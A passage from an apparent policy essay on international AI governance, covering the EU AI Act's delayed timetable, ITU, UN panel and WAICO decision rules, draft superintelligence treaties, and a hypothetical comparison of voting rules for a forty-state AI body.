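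EU lawmakers then changed the Act's timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, under which the high-risk duties would begin only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on a fixed final date if that came first. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates alone. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, such as lifts. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives both dates.

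Late standards were the main official reason for the postponement, but many companies had also lobbied for one, and some would probably have done so even if the standards had been ready. The choice of fixed dates matters for similar systems because, if a law begins only when its standards are finished and company employees write much of them, companies can delay the law by working slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive, though the duties may then begin before the standards exist.

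The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed a faster route. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, and nearly a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could comment. The work began in September 2024 and the code came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late, without a vote. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code could go ahead without everyone's agreement because a company that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

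### The ITU and its 2026 conference

The ITU has more than 100 Recommendations on AI. Most concern networks and media, including a 2019 standard for fitting machine learning into telephone networks. Firms that are Sector Members help write and approve these Recommendations.

The dispute is over how much further the ITU should go on AI. The 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference adopted Resolution 214, the conference's first on AI, which combined a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from European governments. ITU staff have since widened the work. The Secretary-General told the Council in the *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* that the ITU's AI activities include standards, policy and training, and that staff had requested more money for them.

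By the time the next conference opened in Doha on 9 November 2026, the United States wanted to narrow the resolution it had helped to write. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece that opposes the change, the American proposal would have barred ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. It would also have replaced the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and removed references to shared concerns. The African, Arab and European groups and Australia each proposed modest changes, as did China, India and Vietnam jointly.

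The conference made its decisions by consensus. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reports that the 179 participating states agreed on priorities that include AI, and that these priorities will determine the ITU's work programmes. Any government could have held out, so the text on AI had to be one that neither the United States nor China would block. Because the states did not vote, there is also no count of how many supported the American ban.

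The United States could also limit the ITU's work on AI governance by blocking drafts with policy implications one at a time, because a single state can stop a text on the traditional approval route. American delegates would have to attend every meeting to do this. A ban in the resolution would have spared them that effort and would also have stopped training courses and reports, which do not need this kind of approval.

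### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects but makes no rules. At the dialogue, governments, companies and others discuss policy and the panel's findings.

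The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* puts the number of candidates at more than 2,600. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them. António Guterres, the Secretary-General at the time, recommended 40, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations. An employee of an AI company can therefore sit on the panel, though only as an individual.

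The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments because it objected to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). Desmarais (2026) reports that Russia, China and the United States' European allies voted in favour. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that a vote had been held.

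Only 121 of the 193 members took part, so the 117 votes came from about 61 per cent of the membership. The vote still showed that the United States was almost alone in objecting. If the Assembly had acted by consensus, the American objection might have delayed the appointments for months, much as one group's objections held up the zilpaterol limits in Codex.

Seats on the panel do not depend on a country's size or its role in the AI industry. IISD's *UN Secretary General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* lists two nominees each from the United States and Germany, and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people. This spread gives small states a reason to trust the panel's findings. It also means that only a few members can come from each of the countries where most advanced models are built, so the panel will have to rely on outsiders for much of its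 knowledge of those models.

Two Americans sit on the panel although their government voted against it. At the IAEA and ICAO, a government nominates the specialists and can refuse to send one. Individuals could apply to this panel, so the American government could not keep American scientists off it by refusing to take part, though it can still ignore what they write.

The General Assembly appointed the panel less than six months after the resolution, with terms starting on 12 February 2026, and the panel had preliminary findings by July. The first Global Dialogue discussed them in Geneva that month (Yao 2026, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Fudan University). An expert panel that only describes evidence can work this quickly because its findings don't require any government to change a law. For the same reason, a government that dislikes the findings has little need to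 fight them.

### WAICO

China has built the only new organization in the group that would have member states, a budget and a formal voting rule. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

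*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, which represents European standards organizations in China, lists 37 WAICO members as of August. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but no G7 or EU country. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though the share of each is closer to two-fifths. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

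The agreement gives WAICO two organs, a Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras 2026). The Council meets in plenary session once a year and needs two-thirds of all member states for a quorum, so every member has a seat and no seats are reserved or elected. It decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting if every effort at consensus fails. The Council elects its own chair, with regard to geographical balance.

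WAICO's decision rule is close to that of Codex, but Codex can adopt a standard by a simple majority, while a WAICO vote needs two-thirds. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than that. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and 18 votes are enough if all 26 vote, which is just under half the membership.

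The agreement comes into force after only three ratifications, while ICAO needed 128 to add four seats to its Council. Magliveras warns that an organization of three members could reach decisions with one vote in favour. That would require every other member present to abstain, since one vote is less than two-thirds of two or three. If all three voted, any two could outvote the third, even if the third was China. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first member to ratify, on 6 November 2026. The low threshold lets the organization start quickly, but it also lets the first few members settle the rules of procedure, the budget and the appointment of senior staff before most others join.

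The signed WAICO agreement gives companies no voting rights, although some commentators in 2025 had expected them to receive some. Companies appear in it only as possible donors, alongside individuals, governments and international organizations. The Council must approve each contribution and be satisfied that it does not distort WAICO's purposes. The Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations. It can also set up working groups, where companies might eventually take part, as they do on ICAO's panels.

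Members' yearly contributions will be based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and a special one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Unlike in ETSI, members that pay more do not get extra votes. China is home to more than two-fifths of the people living in member states but has less than 3 per cent of the votes.

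Equal votes may limit China's influence less than these figures suggest. China proposed the organization, hosts its Secretariat and has far more AI specialists than most of the other members, so it will probably supply many of the drafts. Chinese organizations already write almost half of the contributions to the ITU's standards sector, where member states have equal rights. SESEC also asks whether WAICO's open structure will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

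Most of WAICO's stated purposes are about cooperation and training, and it covers only civilian AI. But one of its functions is to align members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could adopt binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN would find it hard to leave these out of later negotiations. Any state may apply to join, the agreement sets no membership criteria, and a member can leave after giving a year's notice. Binding rules would therefore be fragile in practice, because a government that disliked one could leave.

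### The network of AI institutes

Governments that had set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities, chose a looser arrangement, a network with no treaty, quorum or votes. They agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Membership is by invitation, and members choose which work to take part in.

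Yao notes that Britain and the United States have dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The network did the same in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

Its main products are joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. American, British and Singaporean teams carried out the first on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the scores. They had results ready for the San Francisco meeting, six months after Seoul. Later rounds covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and more languages. A standards committee needs this kind of slow, detailed work before it can write a test that different laboratories will run in the same way.

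The network can work quickly because it has few members, they have similar aims, and its decisions are not binding. Unlike most standards bodies, several of its institutes also have access to unreleased models, under voluntary agreements with the companies. The network could not stop a company from withdrawing that access.

Countries outside the network have no right to join and no formal way to object to its methods, although those methods may later reach them through ISO or the purchasing rules of large companies. China formed a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but the association does not belong to the network, so joint testing with Chinese institutes would need a separate agreement. Kenya is the only founding member of the network on SESEC's list of WAICO states.

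## Choosing seats and votes for an international AI body

Most proposals for a new AI body describe its tasks at length but barely cover how it would vote. The main exceptions are two draft treaties that would ban building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

### What the proposals settle

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that borrows from ICAO, the IMO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has about forty members and sets rules against money laundering. The organization would certify countries, not companies, by checking that their laws meet international standards and that their regulators enforce them. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those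 countries. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its firms.

Trager and colleagues want the board to include leading AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society. They suggest reserving places for the states with the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They list three ways to give powerful states more influence but do not choose among them: weighted votes, permanent seats, and consensus, which in practice favours the powerful. They also leave open whether the organization would belong to the UN or include private members. They want states to agree on the structure within six months of a summit. The IAEA's founders took about fourteen months to get from a circulated draft to an approved Statute, with far fewer states involved.

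In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe four possible institutions, one of which would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. They think a small group of leading or like-minded states could deal with urgent risks first, but warn that such a group may find it harder to recruit other countries later. They say it is unclear which procedures would be both legitimate and effective. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, leaves the same question to future work.

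In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which the General Assembly has since created. It did not propose a rule-making agency, so it needed no voting rule for one, but it thought a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew. It also found that seven countries took part in all seven of the non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, wants a "funded seat at the table" for developing countries. Without funding, a country may be unable to use its seat, as with the empty vice-chairs' seats at the ITU.

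The draft treaties are much more specific. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Many existing models exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

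An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. The Council could invite other governments to join its debates without a vote. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement is easier to adapt if few parties have to consent to changes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the power to approve changes with the Council.

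*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the same case about extinction, has most of the same technical provisions, but its institutions are closer to the IAEA's. Every party would have one vote in a yearly conference. Five of the 15 seats on the Executive Council would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten to members elected with regard to geography. Each council member would have one vote, with no vetoes. If 24 hours of talks on a technical limit failed to produce consensus, a majority of those present and voting would decide. The quorum is ten, so six governments could keep a new limit in force.

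Permanent membership of the Security Council is a poor guide to importance in AI. Russia, France and Britain have far less computing power than the United States and China, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not in the UN. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules by declaration, as it does for nuclear inspections.

AI companies have also made proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman favour measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing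 among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026), the chief scientist had suggested the measure a week earlier.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. It leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever had already written that such limits should be set democratically. A short commentary by Downes (2026), *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the new proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh,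 because a shared measure would help any body that set limits later. But labs that set their own limits can also raise them, and competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products unless governments allow it.

| Proposal | Who decides | How | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A board of leading AI states, other states, experts and civil society | – | Number of seats, voting rule, link to the UN |
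| Ho and colleagues | Governments, possibly with others | – | Membership and voting rule |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Consensus, with a veto over the technical body | Who joins the Council later |
| If Anyone Builds It | 15 governments, five with permanent seats | One vote each, mostly by simple majority | Much of the detail in the annexes |
| OpenAI | The labs | – | The first limit, who checks, any penalty |

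### One vote among forty states

Suppose a body has forty member states. State A has 70 per cent of the computing power used for advanced AI and state B has 15 per cent. Ten states have 1 per cent each, and the other twenty-eight have about 0.18 per cent each. The numbers are invented, though A and B roughly resemble the United States and China.

The body votes on a safety rule that would require outside testing of any very large model before its release. A and nine of the smallest states oppose it. The other thirty, including B, support it.

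| Rule for adoption | Where something like it exists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | UN climate talks | Fails, because A objects |
| Simple majority | Codex | Passes with 30 of 40 votes |
| Two-thirds of members | WAICO, if consensus fails | Passes, since 27 votes are enough |
| Two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against | ISO | Just passes, with exactly a quarter against |
| Majority of computing power | INTELSAT, by investment | Fails with 28.4 per cent |
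| Two-thirds of votes weighted by the square root of computing power | Nowhere | Narrowly fails with 64 per cent |
| 55 per cent of members with 65 per cent of computing power | CEN, by population | Passes the first test and fails the second |
| Two-thirds, then objections from a third of members or from half the computing power | IMO, by tonnage | Passes, then A blocks it alone |
| Two-thirds, with opt-outs | ICAO | Takes effect, and A opts out |
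| Agreement of A and B | Scher and colleagues' draft | Fails, because A objects |

The table treats all forty states as voting, and under ISO's rule as participating members. ICAO's Council would vote on behalf of the rest.

With equal votes, the supporters win comfortably, but A and its nine allies stay outside the rule, so it covers only 28.4 per cent of the computing power. Weighting votes by computing power avoids this problem because no rule can pass if A opposes it. However, it also lets A adopt rules alone. A standard that suited A's own companies would pass with 70 per cent of the votes even if the other 39 states opposed it. Under a simple majority, A would have all the voting power and the others none, a more extreme case of the gap between weight and power in the Banzhaf example.

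The square-root rule gives A a quarter of the votes, about two and a quarter times B's. The safety rule then fails narrowly, though the support of one more small state would not be enough to pass it, and the outcome depends on whether the drafters set the threshold at 60 per cent or two-thirds. This makes the square-root rule a plausible compromise on paper, but it would be hard to defend in a negotiation, because negotiators would struggle to explain to a parliament why its country's votes depend on the square root of its data centres.

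Under the shipping rule, the nine small opponents make no difference. Together with A they are ten states, four short of a third of the members, so A's computing power alone blocks the rule. Designers could require objectors to meet the computing test and also number at least four states, as the EU's Council does for blocking minorities. A could then no longer block the rule alone, but it still could if three of the nine objected too.

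With a council, the result also depends on which states happen to hold seats. Suppose forty states used the 15-seat council in the book's draft treaty, where eight votes are a majority. If the council reflected the split among all members, the rule would pass by about 11 to 4. In the worst case, A and all nine allies would hold seats, and the rule would fail by 10 to 5 although three-quarters of the members wanted it.

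### Reserved seats without a veto

The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, from the Washington negotiations of 1956 to China's entry in 1984, suggests that an AI body would need to guarantee seats for the leading AI states when it starts, but would not need to give them a veto.

However, the nuclear powers had less to lose from the IAEA than A has from this body. They wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the agency mostly inspected those other countries. Trager and colleagues stress that the major powers shared this interest, whereas they compete in AI, and some may hope to use inspections to learn about rivals' companies. A rule on testing large models would apply mainly to A. With one vote in fifteen, A may then expect that taking a seat would mean being publicly outvoted.

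The best reply is that a seat without a veto still has value. A's delegates would see drafts early, bargain over the wording and help choose the officials. If A can opt out of a standard, it doesn't need a veto to protect itself, and a veto would let it block the standard for everyone else. In the forty-state example, the thirty states that adopt the rule without A can base their own laws and purchasing on a common text, which they would not have if A had vetoed it.

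An AI body could have two councils. One would be elected, like ICAO's, and set rules for software used in hiring or lending. The other would have automatic seats, like the IAEA's, and supervise the training of the most advanced models.

Allocating seats automatically requires a measure that outsiders can check. "Most advanced in AI" would be as open to dispute as the IAEA's criterion, and computing power is easier to count. Scher and colleagues would require every state to register each cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to update the register at least every 90 days. A statistical office could use the same register to calculate the seat allocation every three years.

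Allocating seats by computing power has the same weakness as allocating them by shipping tonnage, because the asset and its owner can belong to different countries. If an American company builds a data centre abroad, the drafters would have to decide whether its chips count for the host or for the United States. If they count for the host, small countries with cheap electricity may gain seats, much as Liberia gains tonnage by registering foreign-owned ships. If they count for the owner's home state, that state may get credit for machines it cannot inspect. Using one register for both seats and inspections would at least discourage exaggeration, because a state would have to show inspectors the chips it claimed.

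The treaty should fix the method of allocation and a maximum size for the council, and leave the resulting numbers to a regular decision by the assembly. Otherwise, changing the numbers could mean a long wait for national parliaments, as it did with the IAEA's 1999 amendment. The book's draft treaty would be even harder to change than the IAEA's Statute in one respect, because amendments need the acceptance of every party. However, an amendment recommended by the council passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This rule would have spared the IAEA the wait for parliaments that had no objection, though a single government could still block an enlargement.

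### Expert drafting and the role of firms

Experts should draft the tests, and governments should decide how much risk to accept. The zilpaterol dispute supports this division, because JECFA's assessment narrowed the dispute to questions of policy. If A opposed the testing rule because the tests gave different results in different laboratories, experts could investigate and answer. But the members should vote if A's objection was that testing would delay its companies, because no expert could settle that. The body should let governments give such reasons openly, which Codex does not.

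AI experts have less research to draw on than food scientists. Ho and colleagues note that research on the risks of advanced AI is also limited compared with climate science, where 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on some 14,000 papers to write the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They want an expert commission's decision-makers to be geographically diverse and its working groups to be mostly scientists. They concede that broad representation may reduce scientific competence, and that smaller, less official panels may sometimes be more useful.

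Companies hold much of the missing evidence. JECFA had to rely on a drug company for its residue studies, and the AI institutes test unreleased models only because companies let them. An AI body's experts would also depend on companies' cooperation unless members' laws required companies to hand over test results.

This dependence is the best argument for giving firms a formal role, and perhaps votes. Firms that helped make decisions would have a reason to share what they know. But if votes were weighted by turnover, as at ETSI, a few large developers could block a safety rule that protects people who aren't represented.

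Firms would serve better as non-voting advisers with the right to see every draft, submit evidence and receive a written answer to each objection. Similarly, IETF working groups must address objections on their merits. Industry observers at ICAO can shape a text without voting on it.

If founders did want private voters, Trager and colleagues point to a better model than turnover. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. If an AI body copied this and required two-thirds of the combined vote, the economic chamber would hold exactly a third. Even voting together, its members could not block a proposal that everyone in the other two chambers supported, but they could with one ally from either chamber. Someone would also have to decide which campaign groups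 qualify for the other chambers.

### Keeping limits up to date

The most serious practical objection to all of these bodies is that AI changes faster than they do. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. The table shows how far that cost would fall, at this rate, in the time existing procedures take.

| Procedure | Time | Fall in cost over that time |
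|---|---|---|
| Silence for 90 days, as for amendments in the book's draft treaty | 3 months | 1.3 times cheaper |
| Tacit acceptance at the IMO, at its fastest | 16 months | 4.6 times cheaper |
| Adoption of a typical ICAO standard | About 2 years | 10 times cheaper |
| Drafting and approval at ISO | About 3 years | 32 times cheaper |

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that took three years to agree could therefore allow much more capable models than its drafters intended. Some of the fall in cost may come from cheaper chips, which do not affect a limit counted in operations, so the models it allows would improve more slowly than the table suggests. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ FLOP as an example of a threshold at which developers should need a licence. Two years later, Scher and colleagues chose the same threshold for making training illegal.

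Both draft treaties let the Director-General, the body's chief official, change a limit immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it, so the voting rule determines whether it continues. If the Director-General tightened a limit over A's objections, A could end the change under Scher and colleagues' draft by withholding its consent, but under the book's draft it would need a majority of the council on its side.

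The emergency power is worth copying, with some restrictions. It should allow an official to tighten limits but not to loosen them, since mistakenly tightening them is easier to reverse. An official should not be able to renew an expired change every month without a vote. The treaty also has to specify what happens to a training run already under way, because a company might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

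For routine changes the default could work the other way. Unless the council voted to hold it, a limit might fall by 44 per cent every six months, which matches the tenfold fall in two years. Members who did nothing would get an up-to-date limit, and A could stop the reduction only by winning a vote. The formula would also need an end date, because without a review a rule for the largest laboratories would soon apply to university departments. Starting from 10²⁴, the limit would reach 10²² in four years, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips can perform that much computation in about a week.

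Limits that can be revised quickly still need to measure the right thing. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. OpenAI's perplexity score is a closer measure of capability, but a lab can calculate it only after at least some training. The score also depends on the text the model has to predict, so a lab that trained on that text would get a misleadingly good result. A body could use computation to decide which training runs to inspect, and test results to decide whether the lab may continue training or release the model. Experts would revise the tests, without needing a treaty amendment.

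Few countries' laws could currently incorporate a numerical limit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that seventeen of the twenty define which general-purpose models their rules cover, and fifteen of those rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a number. Countries would probably adopt a limit faster if the international body published template legislation with it.

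### Opt-outs and market access

An opt-out lets a body adopt a rule over a minority's objections without driving the minority away. Trager and colleagues want to back AI rules with import restrictions, much as the threat of closed airspace backs ICAO's standards, and would make such restrictions a condition of certification. This would make enforcement the default, so a government would have to make an effort to avoid it. They cite a study of international treaties which found that agreements linked to trade were much more likely than others to achieve their aims.

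One country's refusal can spread to others. After an airliner crashed in Egypt in 2015 shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, Britain stopped all flights to and from that airport. It acted alone, but other governments could consider its decision when making their own. An AI body could encourage this by publishing its findings about each country's regulator.

In the forty-state example, market access would probably persuade most of A's nine allies to comply, because each has a tiny AI industry and would gain little by opting out if thirty countries then closed their markets to it. That would raise the rule's coverage from 28.4 to 30 per cent of computing power.

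It would work much less well on A. Countries can turn away a substandard airline because others will fly the route, but the thirty supporters might depend on A's companies for most of the AI they use, so refusing those companies could hurt the thirty more than it hurt A. A could retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over the IMO's charge on shipping emissions, and some supporters might back out, as happened there. Enforcement is also harder than for aircraft, which have to land somewhere. Foreign AI services arrive over the internet, and anyone can copy a published model.

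Supporters have the most leverage over purchases they control, such as software for hospitals, banks and government offices. Companies in A would have to pass the tests to win those customers, whatever their own government thought. If enough of them did, A's objection would carry much less weight at home, because its companies would already be paying for the tests.

None of this helps when a harm can reach a country without access to its market. A country can protect its passengers from a badly run foreign airline by keeping the airline out, but it cannot protect its hospitals this way from a cyberattack carried out with a model trained in country A. If the largest developer opts out, everyone else remains almost as exposed to such dangers as before.

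One answer is to divide the rules into two classes. Most would need the votes of two-thirds of the members and would allow opt-outs. A short list of limits on the most dangerous activities would allow none, and would take effect only once states with, for example, 80 per cent of the computing power had accepted them. Similarly, the Paris climate agreement could take effect only once at least 55 parties producing at least 55 per cent of emissions had joined. The computing-power condition would give A a veto over the short list, but it would also assure B that it would not have to hold back while A carried on. Without that assurance, B would probably refuse to sign. Meanwhile, the thirty supporters could adopt the same text as an ordinary standard and apply it at home.

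The two-class system does not produce a binding limit on A against its will, and no system of votes could.

### If the leading states stay out

The United States may not join an international AI body. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international cooperation on AI at the UN, while President Trump said the United States "rejects" global governance (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). His government had already voted against the UN's scientific panel and tried to narrow the ITU's work on AI. OpenAI itself favored a global coalition led by the United States that September (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026).

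Scher and colleagues' two-member council is the most direct attempt to solve this problem. It would give the United States and China complete control over an agreement that neither could trust the other to keep without inspections. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join because of the two powers' influence, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or, if necessary, under pressure of sanctions. In the forty-state example, 38 states would follow rules on which they had no vote. Governments that called the IAEA's designated seats colonial in 1956 would be unlikely to accept that for long. The council might still be tolerable as an emergency agreement between two powers, especially with an expiry date, but it is a poor basis for a body that writes everyday rules for everyone.

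A body could also begin without A and keep a seat open for it. The opt-out makes this easier, because A could later join, sit on the council and still decline particular rules. Meanwhile, the members could develop tests, train regulators and agree on what to require from suppliers. Codex and ICAO show that such work is useful even when a major power rejects individual standards.

The remaining members cannot limit the most advanced models without A. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The same reasoning applies to B, which has even less reason to stop if A is already ahead. A body without A should therefore not use its short list of binding limits, or claim that thirty signatures amount to control.

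### Rival bodies

The states might also divide between two organizations, one founded by A with its nine allies and the other by B with the remaining twenty-nine states. Each would reach agreement more easily than the full forty, since its members already agree about testing. However, A's organization would include only a quarter of the states, and B's would lack the 71.6 per cent of the computing power held by A's members. A developer in A could be certified under the weaker rules of A's organization, and each government that bought its product would have to decide whose certificates to accept.

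Something like this is already happening with China's WAICO and the network of AI institutes, and a merger looks unlikely. The study of middle powers offers some hope, because it found that nearly all twenty jurisdictions regulate the same four functions in similar terms and draw on the same few international texts. The jurisdictions differ on nearly everything else, including the legal form of their rules.

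Tests for AI models would be easier to agree on than limits, and rival bodies could use the same test but require different scores. ISO's AI committee is a natural place to write such a test because American and Chinese delegations both vote there.

The remaining task is to get each side to trust the other's laboratories. The IEC already does this for electrical products. According to Trager and colleagues, the organizations that test products in its system review one another, and participating countries are not allowed to require certified products to repeat the same tests. An AI version would need inspectors from each bloc to visit the other's laboratories, a much smaller concession than sharing a council.
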